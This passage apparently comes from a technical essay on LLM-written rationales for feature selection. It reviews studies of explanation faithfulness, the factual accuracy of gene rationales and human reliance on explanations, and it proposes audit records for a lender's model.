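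Here $m$ is the average estimate, $c_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$, and $c_{jk}$ is what features $j$ and $k$ contribute jointly beyond their separate effects. Pan and colleagues keep only the strongest pair. The residual $r$ is whatever the other terms fail to explain. They prefer to report it openly, whereas SHAP has no such term because its contributions must add up exactly to the prediction. They calculate each contribution from small changes in a feature among people whose values fall in that range, so the model doesn't have to evaluate unrealistic combinations of strongly correlated features.

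Their application estimates how much an advanced mathematics course raises a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. The account for one student looks like this:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| High mathematics achievement | −0.0409 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
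| Mathematics achievement and school climate jointly | −0.0156 |
| Residual | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 |

A larger language model turned about 7,300 of these accounts into prose. Pan and colleagues let it interpret a contribution only with stock phrases derived from the statistical model, so that it couldn't invent a mechanism. They then fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, which has about two billion active parameters, to produce the estimate, the breakdown, the prose and a recommendation from the student's characteristics alone.

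The audit has four layers. The first checks that the terms add up and that every number in the prose comes from the breakdown. The second checks whether the cited features are the influential ones, and the third checks whether the recommendation is correct. The fourth measures how often the model recommends the course to students whom the course would harm.

On 1,834 students not used in training, 98.8% of the texts passed the check on their numbers and wording. The main reason matched the original statistical model's for 80.6% of students. The estimates were less accurate. They correlated with the original estimates at 0.71 but stayed too close to the average, ranging from 0.005 to 0.547 instead of from −0.226 to 0.612. The statistical model had advised 34 of the students against the course, but the language model recommended it to all 34. Its recommendations matched the statistical model's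 for 98.1% of students, the same rate as recommending the course to everyone.

A simulation with known true effects shows why a high pass rate can mislead. The researchers trained the language model once on the true effects and once on estimates from a realistic statistical model. In these runs, about 97% of the simulated people benefited from the treatment.

| Result | Trained on true effects | Trained on estimates |
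|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true effects | 0.925 | 0.723 |
| Cited features that don't change the effect | 0% | 26.3% |
| Texts whose numbers match their own breakdown | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| People harmed by the treatment for whom the model recommends it | 28.9% | 100% |

The texts were equally consistent in both conditions, although in the second condition a quarter of the cited features were irrelevant and the language model recommended the treatment to everyone it would harm. Most of these errors came from the statistical model, which recommended the treatment to 92.6% of those it would harm. Checking the arithmetic catches invented numbers and reversed signs, but a false account can still pass the check. The audit also does not change individual terms to see whether the language model's estimate changes, so the stated breakdown may not be how the model arrives at its estimate.

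The lender could adopt the breakdown without training a language model to write it. Once it has a classifier, it can list each feature's contribution to each borrower's prediction and compare the list with the rationales from the selection stage. If the classifier is the LASSO from the start of this section, take-home pay contributes nothing to any borrower's prediction. The selector's argument about instalments then explains why the lender included the feature among the classifier's inputs, but it would be false if given as a reason for turning a borrower down.

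## Checking whether the reasons are factually correct

The selector's claim that borrowers pay their instalments out of take-home pay is true of borrowers in general, even if the LASSO gives the feature no weight. To check a claim like this, the lender has to compare it with evidence from outside both models. Faithfulness tests don't make that comparison, so a rationale that states a false belief about credit would pass them if that belief produced the score.

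Conversely, the short explanations in *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* have no effect on the selection, even if they are all true.

The lender can check a statement about its own borrowers against its records, but it needs published research to check a statement about borrowers in general, and that research may not exist.

### Seventeen genes out of fifty

Genetics has better references than lending, because researchers maintain public lists of genes with an established role in a disease. Balan and Feng (2026), in *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection*, used such lists to check which genes a language model chose for telling breast tumours from normal tissue. Their data come from the Cancer Genome Atlas, with 1,095 tumour samples, 113 normal ones and activity levels for about 20,000 genes. (Their results table gives a total of 1,231 samples,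 not 1,208.)

They first trained a neural network on the 5,000 genes whose activity varied most. Then they measured how strongly the network's loss responded to a small change in each gene:

$$\text{score}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_{i,g}}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tumour samples, $x_{i,g}$ is the activity of gene $g$ in tumour sample $i$, and $L_i$ is the network's loss on that sample. The 50 genes with the highest scores became the candidates. They included muscle genes and general immune markers, which probably scored high because tumour and normal samples contain different mixtures of tissue.

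Balan and Feng then had the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judge the candidates. In the prompt, they gave the genes' scores but warned that a high score doesn't make a gene specific to breast cancer. They listed five reasons to reject a gene and three to keep one, and told the model not to select by rank. The model kept 17 genes. Balan and Feng trained the same kind of network on each set of genes and tested it on a fifth of the samples.

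| Genes used | Number | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 5,000 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| All candidates | 50 | 0.725 | 0.832 |
| Kept by the language model | 17 | 0.891 | 0.927 |

The best set is a subset of the worst one, and Balan and Feng attribute its better performance to the removal of misleading genes. They may be right, but they didn't test 17 genes drawn at random from the 50, so a shorter list might have helped this network regardless of which genes it contained. They also didn't compare their results with the LASSO or other classical selectors.

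The comparison used one split of the data and one random seed. Only about 23 of the test samples are normal tissue, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The lead of 0.024 over the 5,000 genes could easily be chance, while the lead of 0.095 over the 50 candidates is less likely to be. Calling every sample a tumour would be right 91% of the time, and all three networks were less accurate than that, partly because the training gave extra weight to the rare normal samples.

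### The audit of the chosen genes

Balan and Feng compared the selection with a list of 101 genes known to matter in breast cancer. They compiled it from two cancer-gene databases (COSMIC and OncoKB), the 50-gene PAM50 test and some established pathways. They also had a list of genes known to be irrelevant.

Of the 17 genes the model chose, 6 were on the list of known breast cancer genes, 3 were known to be irrelevant, and 8 were on neither list. The 50 candidates included 16 known breast cancer genes, so the model missed 10.

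Six hits are about what guessing would produce. A random choice of 17 of the 50 candidates would contain 5.4 known genes on average, and at least six in 48% of draws. Balan and Feng argue that the model helped mainly by rejecting irrelevant genes, not by finding relevant ones. But they don't report how many of the 50 were known to be irrelevant, so we can't tell whether keeping only three of them was better than chance.

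The most striking omission is FOXA1, which controls the activity of other genes and defines the luminal type of breast cancer. It ranked 49th of the 50 candidates, and Balan and Feng suggest the model was more likely to reject known genes when they ranked low.

Leaving out FOXA1 wasn't necessarily a mistake for this classifier, though. *Supervised Risk Predictor of Breast Cancer Based on Intrinsic Subtypes* introduced the PAM50 gene set, which includes FOXA1, to distinguish subtypes of breast cancer. A gene can do that well and still add little to distinguishing a tumour from normal tissue. The reference list may also contain errors. Balan and Feng describe RHOB, one of the six hits, as a PAM50 gene, but it isn't among the 50.

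Balan and Feng call this a faithfulness audit and describe the result as "selective faithfulness". But the audit tests whether the model's choices were correct, not what led the model to make them. They did not check the reasons systematically, although they mention several that use generic or invented language about pathways. A parsing error also prevented them from capturing all the decisions on individual genes.

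### What the model wrote about single genes

The study prints a one-line reason for each of the 17 genes, and anyone can check these. The table compares five of them with published descriptions. Four descriptions come from the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), in the entries *THY1 Thy-1 cell surface antigen*, *MLPH melanophilin*, *LMX1B LIM homeobox transcription factor 1 beta* and *ITGAL*. The one for INPP4B comes from *Inositol polyphosphate 4-phosphatase II regulates PI3K/Akt signaling*, a study of the gene in breast tissue and breast cancer cells.

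| Gene | Status in the audit | Model's description | Published description |
|---|---|---|---|
| THY1 | Known breast cancer gene | Metabolism-related transcription factor | Protein on the cell surface, involved in cell adhesion and communication |
| MLPH | Known breast cancer gene | Involved in the immune response | Part of a protein complex that helps transport pigment within cells |
| INPP4B | Known breast cancer gene | Part of the PI3K/AKT pathway | Regulator of the PI3K pathway |
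| LMX1B | Known to be irrelevant | Member of the GATA family | Member of the LIM-homeodomain family |
| ITGAL | Known to be irrelevant | Member of the TNF receptor superfamily | Part of an integrin found on all white blood cells |

The model was right to choose THY1 but wrong to call it a transcription factor. Transcription factors switch other genes on or off, whereas THY1 sits on the outside of the cell. MLPH also seems to be a correct choice with a false reason, although a missing entry for an immune function is weaker evidence than a direct contradiction. For INPP4B, both the choice and the reason are correct. The model misclassified both irrelevant genes, which may have contributed to its keeping them, but only a test that changes the input could establish that.

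Five genes are too few to estimate an error rate, and a 7-billion-parameter model probably knows much less about genes than the leading models do. The five genes still show that an audit of choices can miss false reasons, since Balan and Feng's audit counts THY1 and INPP4B equally as successes.

It also helps to split a rationale into separate statements before checking it. The printed reason for THY1 contains an error, but it also links the gene to breast cancer, which is true according to the audit. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide either the error or the correct part. Some statements can't be marked true or false. The reason for keeping PRKAG2-AS1, one of the three irrelevant genes, is only that it is a signalling gene with roles in cancer. For XBP1, the model cites "ER signaling", where ER could stand for the oestrogen receptor or the endoplasmic reticulum, a structure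 inside the cell, and XBP1 has links to both.

### A clinician's ratings

Having an expert rate a whole explanation is faster than looking up every statement in it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings in a study of 767 lung cancer patients, 104 of whom had cancer in certain lymph nodes. Language models predicted this risk for each patient. The prompt included the patient's data and a conventional classifier's risk estimate, with instructions to reason step by step, first making an independent estimate and then revising it in light of the classifier's. The average of five replies from GPT-5.4 nano reached an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.752 for the random forest whose estimates the model received.

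One clinician then rated the reasoning in 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 5, considering its logic, factual correctness and any hallucinations. The clinician gave 91 cases a 5 and the other 9 a 4. If the cases were a random sample, this clinician would probably rate no more than about 3% of all the explanations at 3 or below.

This is good evidence that the explanations looked medically sound to one specialist, but we don't know whether a second would agree. Because a single score covers both logic and facts, we also can't tell whether the nine lower ratings reflect factual errors or weak arguments. The ratings can't help a doctor decide which predictions to doubt, because nearly all of them are 5, even though the model ranked the wrong patient first in about a fifth of pairs (AUC 0.781). Yu and colleagues call for larger evaluations with several experts.

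They also take the ratings as a sign that the explanations are not arbitrary texts fitted to the final prediction. This treats correctness as evidence of faithfulness, which it isn't, because a clinician can judge whether an explanation is medically sound but not whether it led to the number. The reply format is slightly better evidence of faithfulness, since the explanation comes before the answer and could at least have influenced it.

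Planting errors in the rationales would test how reliable such ratings are. Suppose a rater receives 100 rationales for genes, ten of which contain a deliberate mistake like the one about THY1. If seven of the ten still get a 5, then a 5 for any of the others is weak evidence that the rationale is correct. A breast surgeon might well miss the THY1 mistake without looking it up, but would be much more likely to notice a false statement about surgery.

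### Giving the model sources

Another approach is to retrieve published text and put it in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. *ReToP* (2026) describes a feature selector, RAFS, that does this for fields such as healthcare by retrieving descriptions of specialised features the model may not know.

*ScaFE* (2026), a system for classifying scars, also records its sources. Its language model searches the literature and writes programs that compute new features. For each feature, it returns a definition, a clinical rationale and a source record with an identifier, the time of access and a supporting passage. The system accepts a record only if the identifier leads to a real source and the passage can be recovered. This should exclude invented references. The passage may still not support the rationale, but having it lets a reader check this much faster.

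Retrieval doesn't always make the text more accurate. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) compared answers to medical questions with and without it. With conventional retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses rated factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Factuality measured statement by statement fell by 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The responses also became slightly less complete.

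Both models are old, and other ways of retrieving and filtering passages may work better. Retrieval is also easier for describing a named gene than for answering a patient's question, since a search for "THY1" in NCBI's database leads straight to the right entry. I expect retrieval to prevent many of the errors in the table, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this for rationales in feature selection.

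### Why better predictions don't vouch for the reasons

The AUC can't reveal the error about THY1, because the classifier receives only the gene's activity levels. LLM-Lasso can use the data to override a language model's bad judgment about a feature, but this changes only the penalty and doesn't correct the false text.

If a selector keeps finding useful features, we can't infer from this alone that it understands the subject and that its reasons therefore deserve some trust. Cancer researchers have made a similar inference. Many studies found that the activity of a set of genes predicted how long patients survived, and concluded that the biological process behind the set was important in human cancer.

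Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this inference with gene sets that have no apparent connection to cancer. One reflected the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, and another came from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 predicted survival no better than random sets of the same size. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors.

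The main reason is that tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and cell division affects much of the genome. In these patients, the activity of 58% of the measured genes correlated with an index of cell division, so almost any large set of genes partly reflects cell division. When Venet and colleagues adjusted for the index, most of the association between the published signatures and survival disappeared.

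*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that Venet and colleagues tested the unrelated gene sets on only one group of patients. It argues that a random set that does well in that group would fail in others. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* later obtained similar results with 48,000 random sets, but it used the same patients, so it doesn't answer the objection. Venet and colleagues had already partly answered it by repeating their broader analysis on a second group. In that group, about half of a large collection of gene sets from all areas of biomedicine were associated with survival, and only about 30% of the breast cancer signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

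Balan and Feng's classifier separates tumours from normal tissue rather than predicting survival, so these percentages don't apply to it. But many genes may differ between the two kinds of tissue, so the 17 genes could do well for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote about them. Comparing them with random sets of 17 genes would show how much the selection contributed, but somebody would still have to look up the reasons to check whether they are correct.

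The lender has the same problem with years in the current job. Suppose the selector's rationale is that long service shows a borrower's reliability, and the feature does improve the AUC. It might do so only because people with longer service tend to be older and earn more. The lender can test this by comparing borrowers of similar age and income. If years in the job no longer predict default among them, the lender can keep the feature but should remove the reliability rationale from its files.

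## What written reasons change for the people who read them

If the reliability rationale stays in the lender's files, a loan officer may well believe it and approve years in the job as a feature without asking for a comparison by age and income. The rationale could also make the officer feel better informed without changing anything else. Tests on readers can distinguish these outcomes, but most cover only some of them.

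### Five things to measure in readers

| Measure | What the loan officer does in the test |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Guesses the classifier's output for a new borrower |
| Catching errors | Picks out predictions or features that are wrong |
| Deciding better | Makes loan decisions, which the researchers compare with what borrowers did |
| Relying appropriately | Follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong |
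| Reported trust or understanding | Rates a statement such as "I understand how the model works" |

The first of these is simulatability again, this time with people as the observers.

Reliance is the share of advice that people follow, whether the advice is right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The review found 22 studies that measured this behaviour objectively. Attempts to improve it, with explanations or by other means, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

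Decision accuracy mixes the two kinds of reliance. Suppose an officer chooses between two options, with advice that is right a share $p$ of the time. If an explanation makes the officer follow right advice more often by $a$ and wrong advice more often by $b$, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta\text{accuracy}=p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes the officer follow all advice, right or wrong, 10 percentage points more often. Accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the advice were right only half the time, the same explanation would not change accuracy. When a study reports only accuracy, readers may therefore think an explanation improved the officer's judgment when it only made the officer follow advice more often.

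### Why ratings can't replace the other measures

Ratings are easy to collect, but they only loosely match behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's reported reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation. Its correlation with how often they used the system's explanations was 0.26.

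Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that readers can also rate an explanation written after the fact above the model's own reasoning. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Some participants also read R1's full reasoning, and others read a defence of the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, readers said yes for 83.0% of the defences and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. When readers found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 66.7% correctly, partly because most of those answers were wrong, so rejecting them was usually correct.

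Whether a reader's rating is informative may depend on how accurate the explanation is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict a simulated classifier from highlighted parts of a curve. Depending on the group, the highlights overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that determined the classification. People predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This last analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people reading a selector's rationales can't know whether their feeling of understanding is reliable, because they rarely know how accurate the rationales are.

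Some participants who predicted the classifier's output well still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used. Success on one behavioural measure therefore doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Three experiments from 2026

Three recent experiments tested text that language models wrote to explain predictions or charts. Lukassen and colleagues used narratives based on SHAP values. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the text was. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) added text to charts that explain a model. The first two found no significant gain in accuracy. The third reported clear benefits, but the three studies did not measure the same things.

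| | Lukassen and colleagues | Marusich and colleagues | Truss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Readers | Two language models | 320 people | 128 people |
| Comparison | Same data without the narrative | Same kind of prediction without a reason | Same chart without text |
| Main measures | Accuracy on five tasks, confidence | Accuracy, reliance, confidence | Rated understanding and rated trust |
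| Main gap | No human readers | No test of predicting the model | No test of comprehension, error detection or reliance |

#### Narratives built on SHAP values

Lukassen and colleagues trained XGBoost to forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 weeks into short narratives, then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments in all. The table shows how often these judgments were correct. The readers had the SHAP values in every row, so the narrative mostly restated numbers they already had.

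| Task | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing a feature | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

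None of the differences in the first four rows is significant. The first two rows are weak evidence in any case. They cover the same task with the same kinds of information, yet accuracy with narratives was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other, a larger gap than narratives made in either experiment. Errors were also "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have scored 48.3%, higher than any result in those two rows. The readers may have been unable to do the task, with or without help.

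The last row shows the most worrying result. With a narrative, readers accepted 85% of the forecasts from corrupted data, compared with 70% without one. Acceptance of forecasts from normal data also rose slightly. The narratives described the SHAP values for the corrupted data as if nothing were wrong.

In the second experiment, Lukassen and colleagues included a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. Accuracy with the placebo was 45.8%, close to accuracy in the other two conditions. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real one. They conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence for this is weak. The placebo's effect just missed significance (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between placebo and real narrative (p = 0.12) doesn't show that they work equally well.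 In the first experiment, adding the narrative to the SHAP values and performance figures did not significantly raise confidence.

It is unknown whether people would react the same way. Lukassen and colleagues expect the gap between quality and usefulness to be larger with people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent prose, but they did not test this.

#### Neutral and persuasive reasons

Marusich and colleagues had human readers predict either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Each participant saw 20 cases, each with the facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also read GPT-4o's reason, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prompt asked GPT-4o for its prediction before its reason, the same order as in GPT-4's printed replies in LLM-Select.

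Reliance differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not (p = 0.44). Only the neutral reasons raised reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected more persuasive text to raise it further. Extremely persuasive text also slowed people down and seems to have worked less well, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off.

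An exploratory analysis suggests why extra reliance did not improve accuracy. When people were shown a written reason, they followed GPT-4o's wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if people had followed right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people per group and 20 cases each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a gain this small, though it is good evidence against a large one.

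Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 did better than GPT-4o, as did 25 of those who also saw neutral reasons, 18 of those who saw persuasive ones and 19 of those who saw extremely persuasive ones. The differences are not significant, so the drop with persuasive text might be due to chance.

#### Text beside an explanation chart

Truss and colleagues showed each participant seven charts, one of which showed the features behind a credit-risk model. Participants saw each chart once with an explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol and once without, and half saw the explained versions first. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with little experience of explanation tools gained the most.

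These results show that people liked having the text. It may well have helped some of them read the charts, but nobody tested this by asking them what a chart meant. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding explanation could also create an illusion of understanding, and that their results fit either account. They also did not vary whether the predictions were right, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

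The texts could also raise trust by adding evidence that a system works. The largest rise in rated understanding, 0.53 points, was for a heatmap of defects on a circuit board. In that explanation, GPT-5.6 Sol added that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82.0% to 93.0%. The researchers had asked for accuracy improvements of this kind in their prompt. The improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but it isn't shown in the heatmap and doesn't help anyone read it.

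Participants spent about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that was not significant. Either the text saved them time on the chart or many of them skimmed it.

### Arguments for both sides

The problem of persuasion is easiest to see in Palod and colleagues' experiment. R1 was right exactly half the time, so an explanation that raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally would not have made readers' judgments more accurate. The table gives the results for all five groups.

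| What people saw with each problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and a summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. A two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but their figures show that the summaries also did both, by a smaller margin. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates for wrong answers has a standard error of about 7 points,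 so even the 7.3-point fall could be due to chance.

The two-sided format is still worth testing for feature selection, since LLM-FS-Agent's Challenger already writes the case against a high score. A lender that files only the Judge's final reasoning would lose any benefit of showing readers both sides.

Showing readers where the sources of advice agree could backfire, though. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photos and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the advice more, although, by design, it was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. If loan officers behave the same way, they may treat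 agreement between selectors as proof and ignore the disagreements the lender wanted them to examine.

Mishra and colleagues also found in this experiment that written explanations improved decisions, because people followed correct advice more often. The rate rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, which accounts for about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy because the advice was usually right. People rejected only about 40% of wrong advice with or without explanations.

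### Fewer features or written reasons?

A selector that writes rationales also gives readers a shorter list of features, which might help them even if they never read the rationales.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the number of features separately from whether people could see how the model worked. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and on ordinary apartments the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed. The experiments did not test written reasons for the features.

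In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's output best when it had two features and visible weights, and worst when it had eight features and visible weights. So when people could see the weights, having fewer features made a large difference to how well they predicted the output.

The advantage did not extend to the other measures. People's estimates were no closer to the predictions of the simple, visible model than to those of the hidden model with eight features. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the simple model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

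Visible weights also made one kind of error harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Two later results fit this explanation. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual layout helped people correct the price and left no significant difference between the two groups.

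*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) again tested the effect of showing people a model's workings, with 280 participants. Those who saw the workings made slightly smaller errors on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The experiment did not vary the number of features, and no later one appears to have.

This means the lender can't measure what the rationales contribute by comparing a classifier that uses all features with one that uses a short list plus rationales. Suppose officers' guesses of the predicted risk are off by an average of 12 points with 20 features, 8 points with five, and 7 points with the same five plus rationales. The short list and rationales together reduce the average error by 5 points, but 4 of those points come from the shorter list, which the LASSO could also have provided.

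### An experiment for feature selection

No published study appears to have tested whether a selector's rationales help reviewers find bad features. The lender could run such a test with a list of 20 recommended features, five of them known to be bad. Every reviewer gets the same list and decides which features to keep, so the number and quality of the features can't explain any difference between groups. Each of four groups gets something different beside the feature's name and description:

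- nothing
- the selector's rationale for that feature
- a rationale that the selector wrote for another feature
- a plain statistic, such as the feature's correlation with default

The third group gets a placebo, as in Lukassen and colleagues' second experiment. A reviewer would notice at once if the text beside "weekday" were about missed payments, so it would work better to swap vaguer rationales, for example by moving "reflects the borrower's financial stability" from income to years in the job. If this group does as well as the group with the correct rationales, the content of the rationales isn't helping.

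The choice of bad features could decide the result in advance. The weekday is an easy case because its correlation with default is zero. If a column headed "missed payments" actually contained weekdays, a rationale based on the name would also be wrong, but a correlation near zero would reveal the error. By contrast, the number of calls from debt collectors correlates strongly with default in past records, but only because the calls come after the borrower has stopped paying, so it is useless for judging a new application. The correlation would be misleading in this case, and a good rationale might include the timing. The test should use several features of each kind across different lists, with results reported separately for each kind.

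The rationales for bad features should also be realistic. Ordering the language model to defend a bad feature tests how well it can argue for a position it was given. Researchers should instead mix bad columns in with the candidates, run the selector as usual, and use the bad columns it recommends, along with the rationales it wrote for them.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Group | Bad features removed | Good features removed | Correct decisions overall |
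|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description only | 50% | 20% | 72.5% |
| Selector's rationale | 40% | 10% | 77.5% |
| Another feature's rationale | 40% | 10% | 77.5% |
| Plain statistic | 70% | 20% | 77.5% |

Rationales raise overall accuracy as much as the statistic does, but only the statistic helps reviewers find the bad features. Reviewers with rationales remove fewer good features and fewer bad ones than the first group, and they score higher only because 15 of the 20 features are good. The placebo raises accuracy just as much, so the gain doesn't depend on the information about the feature in the rationale.

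A fifth group could read arguments for and against each feature. The lender should also ask all reviewers how helpful they found the material, to see whether the group that catches the most bad features also gives the highest ratings.

If the share of bad features that reviewers catch has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires about 100 reviewers in each. Four groups would need about 400 credit analysts, more than most lenders employ. A smaller study could give each analyst all four kinds of material, each for different features, so that differences in skill between analysts largely cancel out. Recruiting the public online would be easier, but laypeople may not know things like when debt collectors start calling, and the experiment is meant to test whether rationales help people who do.

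## Written reasons as a record for audits, regulators and affected people

The lender may want to keep written rationales even if they don't help analysts find bad features, because an auditor, a regulator or a refused borrower may later ask why the model uses a feature. The lender is accountable for its choice if that person can find out what it decided, who made the decision and why, and can challenge it.

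Suppose the file contains a score of 0.9 for missed payments and a one-sentence rationale about past trouble with debt. An auditor also needs the cut-off to tell whether 0.9 was high enough for the feature to be selected. The rationale gives a reason, but the model may not have produced the score for that reason. It also doesn't identify who picked the model, wrote the prompt and approved the feature list, which the auditor needs to know because a language model can't be held accountable for the choice. The rationale is most useful to people who want to challenge the choice, because it contains a claim they can dispute. Their challenge still has to reach someone who can remove the feature and have the classifier retrained.

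### What a usable record holds

Suppose the lender considers a sixth feature, the borrower's postcode, and has the language model score it five times.

| Entry | Example for the postcode | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, date | Another version may give other scores |
| Prompt and metadata | Full text, including the feature's description and any statistics | Shows what information the model had |
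| Outcome | Three missed instalments within two years | A feature may predict one kind of default but not another |
| All scores and reasons | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, each with its text | The average of 0.64 has no rationale of its own |
| Selection rule | Keep averages of 0.6 or more | Connects the score to the decision |
| Rejected features | Weekday, average 0.1, with its texts | Shows whether similar features got similar treatment |
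| Checks on the data | Accuracy with and without the feature | Provides evidence that doesn't depend on the text |
| Sign-off | Name, date, reasons for any change to the list | Identifies who answers for the choice |

Four of the five replies explain that a postcode reflects local economic conditions. The fifth, with the score of 0.4, warns that it can reveal a borrower's ethnicity. If the lender files only the rationale with the highest score, the warning is lost. An employee who wanted the postcode in the model could also rerun the prompt until no reply contained the warning, and an auditor could detect this only from a log of every run.

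### The log from a diabetes study

In *Modeling Diabetes Risk and Progression With Public Health Data*, Li, Amat and colleagues (2026) kept much of this information. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo screen 9,976 variables from a US health survey for relevance to diabetes. The model received each variable's name and description, plus related concepts from six medical ontologies (structured vocabularies), but no data about participants. For each variable, it returned a score from 0 to 1, a class (direct, indirect or unrelated) and a short note. The researchers selected the 200 highest-scoring variables and logged the settings, the data and ontology versions, and the model's replies.

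They then audited the selection by hand and compared it with 200 variables from each of two classical methods. They counted a variable as noise if it was an administrative artefact, such as the interviewer's ID, or had no clear causal or actionable relevance to diabetes.

| Selector | AUC | Noise among the 200 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with ontologies | 0.82 | 70 |
| Mutual information | 0.78 | 110 |
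| LASSO | 0.73 | 135 |

The language model did best, although the standard probably favours methods that choose variables by their meaning. The main text doesn't say who did the audit, or whether they knew which method had picked each variable.

The researchers' own audit found that 35% of the variables the language model selected were noise. The model had written a note for each of them, so having to give a reason did not keep them out. The audit did not check the notes, so we don't know how many were false.

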